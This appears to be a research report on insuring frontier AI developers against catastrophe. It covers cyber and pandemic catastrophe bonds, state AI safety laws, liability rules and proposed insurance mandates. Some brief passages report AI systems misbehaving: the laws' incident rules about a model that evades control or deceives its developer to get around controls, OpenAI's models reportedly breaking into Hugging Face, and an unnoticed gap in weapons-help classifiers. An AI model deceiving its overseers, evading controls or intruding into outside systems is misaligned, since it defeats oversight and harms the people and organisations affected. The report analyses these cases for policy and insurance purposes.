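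Class C has almost the same expected loss that Reti and Weil assume for AI bonds. At Class C's price, their $50 million a year would buy about $476 million of cover, close to their initial estimate of $500 million. Their initial price is therefore roughly what investors charge for cyber risk. But investors would probably charge more for AI, because cyber insurers have years of claims data and several competing models.

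There is some evidence that familiarity has made cyber bonds cheaper. Beazley's multiples fell from 10.5–11.3 in 2024 to 5.1–8.5 in the 2025 bond. According to Artemis, two executives of the broker Gallagher Re also said in a report that the "innovation premium" was eroding. AM Best suggests another explanation, that Beazley and Chubb worked hard to show investors their customers, models and prices. It warns that new sponsors might not do as well.

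A comparison between sponsors supports that warning. AXIS paid 9.75% in 2023 for an expected loss of 1.97%, while Beazley paid 10.5% two years later for an expected loss of 2.05%. The comparison is rough because the two insurers have different customers and used different modelling firms, but it suggests that disclosure lowered Beazley's own price more than the price of cyber risk in general. If AI bonds work the same way, one developer's disclosure might do little to make cover cheaper for the others.

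### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. Early estimates of the insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to Trout, and premiums did not rise much afterwards.

None of the cyber bonds paid out. Artemis reports that Swiss Re's bond starts to pay when the industry loses $9 billion, six times the highest of those estimates. The bonds based on one insurer's losses were also far from paying, since AXIS would have had to bear at least a third of the industry's loss for its bond to pay. Investors were evidently not deterred, because Beazley sold its $210 million bond two months later.

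The outage was a weak test. Even the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers only about $3 billion, though it would cost them more today because more companies have cover. One model that Trout cites puts the worst American cyber loss expected in 250 years at $30 billion, enough to wipe out Swiss Re's bond. A hurricane bond paid in full in 2005, which showed investors that the contracts worked, but no cyber bond has yet faced a large claim.

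A dispute is quite likely. Pain notes that cyber policies differ in how they define a covered event and in how they exclude war and failures of critical infrastructure. If a government's hackers caused the damage, the insurer would have to decide whether its policies covered an act of war, and investors would then have to accept that decision.

### Why sponsors stopped selling cyber bonds in 2026

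No Rule 144A cyber bond appeared in 2026 until late in the year. On November 23 Beazley was marketing one to raise at least $200 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026). Its $160 million bond from May 2024 matures around the end of 2026, so most of the new bond would replace expiring cover. If Beazley raises exactly $200 million, the market will total about $860 million, still 30% smaller than a year earlier.

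Cheap reinsurance explains the gap in sales better than investor doubt does. Cyber reinsurance prices fell by 32% at the January 2026 renewals, the steepest fall on record, according to Gallagher Re figures in Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. If a bond and ordinary reinsurance had each cost an insurer 9% of the limit in 2025, a 32% fall would have cut the cost of the reinsurance to 6.1%. Bond investors would have had to cut their price by as much to match it, and the insurer would still have had to pay lawyers and modellers to set up the bond.

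Investors had plenty of money. Strong demand for Beazley's December 2025 bond let the insurer raise $300 million instead of the $200 million it first sought, and the riskiest notes paid less than the range it had suggested. Sales of catastrophe bonds of all kinds were heading for a record in 2026 (Evans, *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026*, 2026). Brittany Baker of the modelling firm CyberCube said in September that there was no shortage of appetite for cyber risk (Artemis, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, 2026), though CyberCube earns money from these deals and has a reason to sound optimistic. But S&P also named competition from ordinary reinsurers as the main obstacle in 2025, and expected AXIS and Swiss Re to let their bonds lapse, according to Artemis.

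Investor caution still affects the price. Property bonds had an average multiple of 2.97 in 2025, far below those of the cyber bonds, partly because the cyber bonds have low expected losses. Pain found that few investors buy cyber bonds, that the bonds trade rarely, and that investors fear an attack could also hurt many of their other assets. A lower price might have kept some sponsors in the market. But investors already had these worries in 2023, when four sponsors sold bonds within two months, whereas the price of reinsurance has changed since then.

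Greater confidence attracts reinsurers as well as bond investors, and reinsurers can usually charge less because they do not need full collateral. A bond market, including one for AI risk, can therefore shrink even while the total capacity for the risk grows. Willard (2026) reports in *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge* that S&P expects cyber bonds to grow if ordinary reinsurance becomes scarce. In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global's analysts expect reinsurers to remain the main source of protection.

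Low demand for cyber insurance also limits the market for cyber bonds. AM Best says take-up is low partly because no law requires it and partly because customers do not fully understand their risk. If more companies bought cyber insurance, insurers would have more risk to pass on to investors.

### What investors said about Mythos and AI risk

In April 2026 the chief executive of the insurer Arch warned that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, could make cyber losses faster, larger and more widespread, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market* (2026). But in July the investment manager Man Group said that existing cyber bonds had considerable protection because they have high thresholds and count the losses from each event separately, as Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*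 reports.

Man Group is right about one kind of danger, a rise in smaller, unrelated attacks. Suppose cheap AI tools led to ten such attacks in a year, and each cost Beazley $200 million. Beazley would lose $2 billion, but its 2025 bond would pay nothing because no single attack had cost $500 million. That per-attack threshold protects investors but makes the bond less useful to Beazley. Chubb's latest bond adds up losses over a period, so its investors are more exposed to a rise in ordinary attacks.

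High thresholds help much less if AI makes single events bigger, as Arch's chief executive fears. An attacker could use an AI model to find a flaw in widely used software and hit thousands of companies at once, and insurers might treat those attacks as one event. A cyber-loss model based on past attacks by people could badly underestimate the chance of such an attack.

Trout finds that insurers price novel risks fairly well once they recognise them, but fail badly with those they have not thought of. Cyber insurers, for example, had not allowed for a pandemic in their prices, and claims jumped in 2020 and 2021 because criminals exploited fear of COVID-19 and the sudden move to working from home. Life insurers, which had priced in the risk of a pandemic, came through it fairly well.

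Investors have said little that amounts to an offer to cover AI itself. Baker described AI as a factor for the future. Luca Albertini of the fund manager Leadenhall said in September 2026 that putting investors' money into cyber, AI and data centre risks would require the right fund structures (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*). Structure matters because many catastrophe bond funds let their clients withdraw money at short notice, while a liability claim against an AI developer could tie up collateral for years. A fund that locked in its clients' money could wait for the courts to rule, but its clients would expect a higher return.

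Bonds for cloud outages come closer to AI risk than most. In 2026 the reinsurer Hannover Re sold a $35 million private bond in its Cumulus Re series, up from $13.75 million for the first in 2024. Earlier bonds in the series would pay out if a named cloud provider's services failed in certain American regions for more than 24 hours, and Artemis presumes that the new one is similar. Investors paid 93 cents for each dollar they will receive in April 2027 if no such outage occurs, a return of about 7.5%.

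A similar bond could cover a long outage at an AI developer, because outsiders can observe whether a service is running. It would protect businesses that depend on the model, but it would not compensate people harmed by a model that was working. Reti and Weil's trigger has to cover that kind of harm, which makes it harder to design.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Pandemic bonds had a trigger based on public data, and they paid out. The sponsor still decided not to sell more.

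After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people, the World Bank wanted a way to get money to poor countries quickly during an outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320 million of three-year bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through derivatives. Donors, mainly Japan and Germany, paid the premiums. Investors ordered about twice as many bonds as the World Bank had for sale.

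The bonds came in two classes. Class A raised $225 million, covered influenza and coronaviruses, and paid 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. Class B raised $95 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases but not influenza, and paid 11.1 points above the benchmark. A coronavirus outbreak could cost Class B investors all their principal, but Class A investors only a sixth of theirs.

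For a coronavirus, the bonds would start to pay only if all of these conditions held:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries the bonds covered.
- At least 20 people had died in each of two or more countries.
- The number of cases was still growing at the required rate.

An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing. The outbreak did not meet the rule about a second country, because only a few people died across the border in Uganda. A separate cash fund gave about $61 million for the outbreak.

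In August 2019 Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* that the bonds' terms made a payout too unlikely, and that any payout would come too late to stop an outbreak. She thought governments should spend the money on detecting and controlling diseases instead. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the scheme "financial goofiness".

COVID-19 seemed to prove the critics right. The 12 weeks ran from December 31, 2019, so no payment was possible until late March 2020, almost two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. In early April, the modelling firm that checked the trigger found that cases in the poorer countries did not yet meet the growth condition. The firm confirmed the payout on April 17, when COVID-19 had killed more than 140,000 people worldwide.

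The bonds and derivatives together paid $195.84 million, which the World Bank's facility divided among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The bonds supplied $132.5 million of the total, with all of Class B and $37.5 million from Class A.

The World Bank replied that investors needed objective conditions they could check. It said it had meant the bonds for rare outbreaks that spread across borders, and the cash fund for smaller ones. The bank also had other ways to help, including a $14 billion COVID-19 package it announced in March 2020.

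The complaint about cost looks weaker in hindsight. The donors paid bond investors roughly $70 million above the benchmark rate over nearly three years, and the bonds paid out almost twice that, though one payout can't show that the price was fair. The complaint about delay is much stronger, because the facility was meant to stop outbreaks early and a 12-week wait made that impossible.

Delay would matter less for an AI liability bond, because it is meant to compensate victims after the harm has occurred. The Ebola case is more worrying, because a trigger that requires a certain number of deaths in several countries could exclude an AI disaster that killed thousands in one country, even though the developer would face enormous claims.

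The World Bank had planned a second round of bonds but dropped the idea by July 2020, and it closed the facility in 2021. It could do this easily because it had no insurance claims to pay. The bonds were one of several ways to spend donors' money, and after so much criticism the donors had little reason to choose them again.

Reinsurers with large life insurance businesses have behaved differently. In 2003 Swiss Re sold a $400 million bond called Vita Capital, which would pay the company if death rates across five countries rose more than 30% above normal, and it sold several successors over the following years. Swiss Re owes money when many insured people die, and European capital rules count pandemics among the risks life insurers must be able to survive. Pandemic risk can therefore support repeated bond sales if the sponsor bears that risk every year.

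### Terrorism and a bank's own mistakes

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers became reluctant to cover the cancellation of large events. In 2003 FIFA sponsored a $262 million bond that would pay out if terrorism or another covered disaster stopped the 2006 football World Cup from being completed. Investors had a simple event to judge and a fixed end date. The tournament took place, investors got their money back, and FIFA returned to ordinary insurers once cover was available again.

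Pool Re, the British reinsurer for terrorism, sold a £75 million bond in 2019 and a £100 million replacement in 2022. It insures terrorism every year, so it had a reason to issue another. Other sponsors have had less reason to do so, because some governments, including that of the United States, already promise to pay for much of the worst damage. Pool Re itself also has a government guarantee.

Investors like terrorism bonds because attacks are unrelated to the weather. Man Group argues that such risks can improve the balance of a fund exposed mostly to American hurricanes and earthquakes, according to Artemis' *Terrorism risk could gain further traction in the cat bond market*. Diversification is a good reason to buy a few of these bonds, even with a weak model of the risk, but it does not attract sponsors to issue them.

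The closest precedent for Reti and Weil's proposal may be a bond from the bank Credit Suisse. The bond raised 220 million Swiss francs in 2016 to cover operational losses, such as those from rogue traders, fraud and computer failures. The insurer Zurich sold the bank a policy and passed risk to investors through a company called Operational Re. The cover began only after the bank's operational losses exceeded 3.5 billion francs in a year.

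Like an AI developer, Credit Suisse knew far more about its own conduct than investors did, and it could make a loss more or less likely. The high threshold helped with both problems because the bank would lose billions before investors lost anything. An AI bond could copy this by paying only after a developer had borne, say, the first $1 billion of losses, but that would make the bond less useful for smaller catastrophes.

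No wider market in such bonds followed, probably in part because of bank regulation. Under the 2016 rules, some banks could use insurance to reduce the capital they held against operational losses by up to 20%. In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a new formula without that discount, removing a direct financial incentive for banks to insure themselves.

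### What makes sponsors come back

Both the successful and the failed bonds attracted willing investors. FIFA and Credit Suisse found buyers for untested risks, and the World Bank received twice as many orders as it needed. Investors will evidently put a small share of a fund into an unfamiliar risk if the return is high and they can easily absorb the loss. This makes a first AI catastrophe bond quite plausible, but it is little indication of whether a $3–5 billion market would follow.

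Sponsors tend to return when they have new liabilities to cover every year. Beazley sells cyber policies continuously, and its need for protection grows with its sales. By December 2025 it had $670 million of cyber bonds and more than $1 billion of cyber cover for large losses, and it planned to start a fund as another way to bring in investors, according to Reinsurance News. By contrast, FIFA wanted to protect one tournament, and the World Bank was running an experiment for its donors.

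A sponsor also has to prefer the bond to its alternatives. Cyber sponsors went back to reinsurers when prices fell, and the World Bank could give out grants instead. A rich AI developer could keep the risk itself, which costs nothing until a catastrophe occurs. A market also needs a steady flow of similar deals, but only four sponsors have brought cyber risk to the public market, and two of them may not return.

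On these tests, a frontier developer that sponsors its own bond looks more like Credit Suisse than like Beazley. Insurers that sell AI policies to thousands of businesses would be more natural sponsors, because they would have losses to pass on every year. But their bonds would cover their own claims, and most of their policies have limits far too small to cover a developer's liability for a catastrophe. To become regular sponsors, developers would need a reason to renew their cover each time a bond matured, such as a legal duty to stay insured for as long as they offered their models.

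## Frontier AI laws on disclosure, audits and liability

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and from 2028 the largest will need annual outside audits. These disclosures and audits should help insurers judge how carefully a developer works, but they give little information about how likely a catastrophe is. None of the three laws appears to require insurance, and they do little to settle when victims can sue. This affects demand for insurance, because a developer that cannot be sued has little liability to insure.

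### What the three laws require

The frontier AI laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and they share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which includes every major developer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

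The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

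| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Large developers must publish a safety framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |
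| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York details come mainly from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and from BillTrack50, a state bill tracker. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard.

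A safety framework describes how a developer tests for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks it finds and protects its models from theft. Under SB 53 and SB 315, large developers must follow their own frameworks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Smaller frontier developers are the least able to pay for a catastrophe, but they have to disclose less about the risk of one. They must also report incidents, but for a new model they need to publish only basic facts such as its release date and intended uses.

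The Illinois audits will check whether a large developer complies with the law and with its own framework. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but may redact trade secrets and security details. New York dropped outside audits from the final version of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In May 2026, state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill, *Require Outside AI Audits* (2026), which went to committee.

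Each developer writes its own framework, so a company could pass an audit by complying with lenient rules. Two developers with clean audits might not be equally safe, so an insurer could not use the audits directly to set prices.

### No duty to insure

Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 requires a developer to buy insurance or prove that it could pay for a catastrophe. None of the ten section titles in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions insurance either. No other law in force appears to impose such a duty on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act requires the private bodies that certify some AI systems, but not developers, to carry liability insurance. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to show they can pay $5 million, which is 0.5% of the smallest loss that counts as an AI catastrophe.

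Illinois could enforce an insurance mandate through SB 315. From January 1, 2027, the law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Lawmakers could add proof of insurance to that filing, somewhat as the nuclear regulator checks for insurance when it licenses a plant. They would also need a much larger fine, because the current one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, while $600 million of cover would cost at least $60 million a year at Reti and Weil's prices.

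### What an underwriter could learn

An underwriter needs to know how often losses happen, how large they are, what the customer does to prevent them, and whether several customers would suffer them together.

| What the underwriter needs | What the laws supply | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Reports of serious incidents, but few near misses | Officials, while the public gets anonymised totals |
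| Severity | Summaries of risk assessments, with no duty to estimate costs | The public, with redactions |
| Controls | Safety frameworks and, in Illinois, audits | The public, with redactions |
| Correlation between developers | Nothing | – |

Catastrophes are too rare for insurers to estimate their frequency from the historical record. If each of five developers had an independent 2% chance of causing one each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years. An insurer relying only on the absence of catastrophes would therefore need about 30 years to rule out a 2% risk with 95% confidence, and developers would have replaced their models many times by then.

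Insurers could learn much faster from near misses, but SB 53 and SB 315 require developers to report few of them. Developers must report theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it if this leads to death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Finally, they must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so probably only the deception rule could have applied, and OpenAI could have argued that it did not.

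Officials will see more than insurers. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws, along with the summaries that large developers send every few months about risks from models they use internally. Starting in 2027, California will produce an annual report with anonymised totals, and Illinois will do the same from 2029. If a report gives a total of three incidents, an insurer may not be able to tell whether they happened at one developer or three. It would also struggle to tell whether the same weakness caused all of them, which it needs to know to assess correlation.

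New York's new AI office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. Davis Polk notes that developers will send incident reports to the department. Its staff could look for failures common to several developers and describe them to insurers in general terms, if confidentiality rules allowed it.

Insurers will also have little information about severity. A risk assessment might conclude that a model could help a skilled person make a dangerous virus, but an insurer would still have to estimate how many people might die, what a court would award for each death and how much of that the developer would owe.

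The laws help underwriters most in assessing developers' safety controls. Before the laws existed, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) criticised many AI labs for revealing too little about their safety measures, tests and governance. An underwriter can now compare a developer's conduct with its published framework. The ban on materially false statements gives developers a reason to be accurate, though a $1 million fine is a weak deterrent for a company with $131 billion on hand.

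An insurer can also ask to see more of an audit than the public does. SB 315 requires a large developer to keep the unredacted audit report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The developer could show this report to an insurer under a confidentiality agreement, and the insurer could refuse to quote without it. Sharing the report with dozens of bond investors would be riskier, so the audits may help ordinary insurers more than catastrophe bond investors. The first audits will not start until 2028, and investors who wanted three years of results would have to wait until about 2031.

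### How far published evidence can support a price

Anthropic already publishes a great deal, including a 186-page risk report in August 2026 that covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

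The classifier gap helps an underwriter because it shows how long an important control can fail before the developer notices. A rating of "low" is harder to use because it doesn't specify an expected loss. At a premium of four times expected loss, $100 million of cover would cost $400,000 a year if "low" meant an expected loss of 0.1% a year, and $8 million if it meant 2%.

Anthropic argued in its previous report, from February, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the report, using non-public material that Anthropic shared, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

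The risk may still have been very low, because a rating can be right even if the evidence for it is weak. But an insurer that found the evidence inadequate would probably add a large margin for uncertainty to its price. Confidential evidence could reduce that margin, or raise the price if it showed that a safeguard was weaker than it appeared in the public report.

New models create a further problem for insurers because a risk report covers a developer's models only up to a certain date. During the term of a three-year bond, the developer could release several more capable models, which may be more dangerous. Investors could cover only named models or reset the price after each release, but a developer might find this cover too unpredictable to be worth buying.

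### How liability law affects demand

Liability insurance pays only what the customer legally owes. A catastrophe that kills thousands of people would cost the insurer nothing if the courts found the developer not liable. The insurer's expected loss therefore depends on both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that victims win in court.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a developer's model causes $10 billion of damage, and the developer has $1 billion of insurance. The chances of winning below are illustrative.

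| Legal rule | Chance that victims win | Expected damages per year | Expected loss on the cover | Annual price at a multiple of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from most claims | 5% | $5 million | 0.05% | $2 million |
| Victims must prove carelessness | 40% | $40 million | 0.4% | $16 million |
| Developer is liable even if careful | 95% | $95 million | 0.95% | $38 million |

Stricter liability gives developers more reason to buy cover, but it also makes cover more expensive. At these prices, a fixed budget of $50 million would buy about $3.1 billion of cover if victims had to prove carelessness, but only $1.3 billion if they did not. Stricter liability would therefore increase the amount of cover only if developers spent much more on it.

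Under current law, victims can sue for negligence, but they would have to show what the developer did wrong. They can also claim that a model was a defective product, although courts are unsure whether AI models count as products, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. If a terrorist used the model to build a weapon, the developer could argue that the terrorist alone was responsible.

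SB 315 expressly gives victims no new right to sue over violations, but it leaves their other legal rights intact. They could still use a published framework or an audit report as evidence that a developer had ignored its own safety rules. The disclosure laws may therefore slightly increase developers' liability and their demand for insurance.

### The liability shield proposed in Illinois

In February 2026 an Illinois state senator introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have removed much of that demand. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. It could instead agree to certain EU safety requirements or let a federal agency test its models.

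Critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through certain autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. A careless developer could therefore be liable if its model's conduct killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but would be protected from liability if it killed 100. This would largely remove the developer's need to insure against harms of the size that AI catastrophe cover is meant for.

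*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI testified in favour of the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, so a test of intent or recklessness sets "the bar very low". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". An OpenAI spokesperson had said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

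The Price-Anderson Act also limits an industry's liability, so a limit is not unreasonable in itself. But it gives victims of a nuclear accident access to about $16.3 billion before the cap applies. Victims protected only by SB 3444's safety documents would have no fund to claim from.

OpenAI later backed away from the shield. In May its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate that the company did not support that part of the bill and that some people had mistaken its silence on the provision for an endorsement, according to testimony quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 instead. On May 22 the Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill will die when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

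SB 315 began as SB 3261, which, according to Munis, would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The enacted version has no such rule.

### A model bill for strict liability

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a bill published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill treats frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts have traditionally treated blasting and storing explosives. It has no legal force unless a state adopts it, and most state legislatures next meet in January 2027.

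The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when the developer holds the evidence. "Impossible" may be too strong, because victims can usually demand documents during a lawsuit, but they would still need experts to show which training choice led to the disaster. The institute expects strict liability to make developers fix problems before release. That incentive should be strongest for losses the developer could pay.

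The bill would not require developers to buy insurance or prove they could pay damages, which it does not cap. The institute itself warns that a single failure could cause more harm than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". Strict liability would give developers more reason to insure, but a rich developer could still choose to go uninsured, and a poor one could go bankrupt.

Several details would make the cover hard to write:

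- Catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths from a developer's models over any 12 months, as well as 100 deaths in one event. If courts found that chatbots had caused 100 separate suicides in a year, the developer could be strictly liable for them. A bond that counted each event separately might pay nothing.
- Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly liable. Suppose a court attributes 90% of a $10 billion loss to the company that trained the original model and 10% to the one that modified it. If the first company is bankrupt, the second could owe the full $10 billion instead of $1 billion. Its insurer would therefore have to assess both companies.
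- Victims would have six years to sue after they discovered an injury or should have discovered it. A developer that let others download its model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. A model released in 2027 could cause harm in 2032 and lead to a lawsuit in 2038, long after a three-year bond had matured.

The bill would also concentrate liability on developers, but less completely than nuclear and tanker law do. It would exempt companies that only use or distribute a model from its strict liability rule, but they could still face claims under other laws, so one catastrophe could still lead to claims under many insurance policies. But the bill would void contract terms that make customers pay for a developer's liability under the bill, so more of the cost would stay with the developer.

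### European liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer can be liable without being careless, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Courts can also order the developer to disclose evidence.

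The EU's old Product Liability Directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new directive removes that option, which matters for AI because millions of people may use the same model. A developer selling in Europe therefore has more reason to want catastrophe cover.

However, only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for business. The directive would mostly not cover a cyberattack that cost companies billions of euros but injured nobody. It also does not require producers to hold insurance, and each EU country must write it into national law, so its effects may vary at first.

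The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that a developer's fault had caused the harm. It would also have required the Commission to review later whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were necessary. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that year. The withdrawal ended the planned review, which could have led to a European insurance mandate.

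### Whether federal law could override the states

As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the three state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not invalidate any state law by itself. That would take further action by federal agencies or the courts.

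A federal disclosure law could preserve the information insurers get under state laws. California and Illinois already let developers comply by following federal rules that are at least as strict on incident reporting, and Illinois also requires equivalent outside audits. National rules could give insurers more information if they put all incident reports in one place and let insurers see patterns across developers. Weaker rules that displaced the Illinois audits would remove the best new source of information about developers' controls.

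Federal action on liability would affect demand much more. A statute that barred victims from suing developers under state law would leave little for liability insurance to cover, even if it also required excellent safety reports. Congress could also limit developers' liability and make them buy insurance in return, as it did with nuclear plant operators in 1957.

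## Proposals to make frontier AI developers insure

No law yet requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, but several proposals would. Cristian Trout's is the most detailed. His mandate would apply to a few developers and cover only certain named catastrophes. He expects ordinary insurers to offer too little of this cover, so his plan relies on developers insuring one another or on regulators compelling insurers to take part. Other proposals would draw money from taxpayers or rival developers. All of them would leave victims with more money, but little of it would come from insurers or investors who had chosen to take the risk.

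Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would gain if insurance became more important in AI policy. According to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), he finished the underlying research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it. Trout's co-authors on the proposal for a developers' mutual, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, founded AIUC, and Kvist is its chief executive, according to the author notes to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist).

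### When insurance makes companies more careful

Trout's 2025 framework starts from how careful a company would be without insurance, facing only market pressure and the threat of lawsuits. Insurance adds moral hazard, which grows with the coverage limit, but it also adds the insurer's efforts to prevent losses. Insurance reduces harm only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Insurance can help only if a developer would otherwise take too little care, and Trout thinks frontier developers probably do. They are racing for market share, rivals can copy the safety research they pay for, and young companies tend to be overconfident. Customers discourage some carelessness by abandoning a chatbot that keeps giving wrong answers, but they have much less reason to leave a developer whose model helped a stranger attack a hospital. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with catastrophes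 whose victims are not the developer's customers.

Insurers may still not make the effort to control risks. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, which favours a few large policies over many small ones. Harms that emerge slowly are hard to control whatever the size of the policy. People who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change what their employers had done.

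A liability insurer can reduce its losses by hiring better lawyers instead of making its customers safer. Strict liability makes this less effective because it leaves lawyers less to dispute. It matters even more if one insurer covers the whole industry, as Trout would like. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer that paid for research into better safeguards could raise the standard its customers are held to and make them easier to sue. The state laws on frontier AI do not impose strict liability, so adding an insurance mandate to them could create an insurer with a reason to keep standards low.

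### The mandate Trout rejects and the one he prefers

Trout sketches two mandates:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Not for infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic failures of AI agents |
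| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Highly rated insurers only, and no captives |

Insurers would probably sell enough cover to satisfy the broad mandate. They would want customers in a new market, so they would offer small policies and learn from claims what to charge. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. Trout expects this mandate to do little to reduce harm, because it would spread insurers' attention over many small customers and leave out the risks that developers neglect most.

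If captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure) qualified, Google and Microsoft could comply without any outsider examining their risks. For the same reason, Trout objects to letting developers show that they have enough assets instead, as Mobil did for its tankers. Allowing either option would also be hard on smaller developers, which would have to buy cover from insurers that had lost their largest potential customers.

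The narrow mandate would force an insurer to study the risk before selling cover, because a single claim could cost it $2 billion. Trout also proposes that insurers search regularly for new threats.

### What happens past $500 million

Trout warns that private insurers would probably not supply much more than $500 million of cover, apparently meaning for one developer. If all five developers could buy that much, their combined cover would be $2.5 billion, just short of Reti and Weil's range of $3–5 billion. Trout thinks insurers might charge 6–10% of the cover each year, which would come to $150–250 million, three to five times the annual budget Reti and Weil assume.

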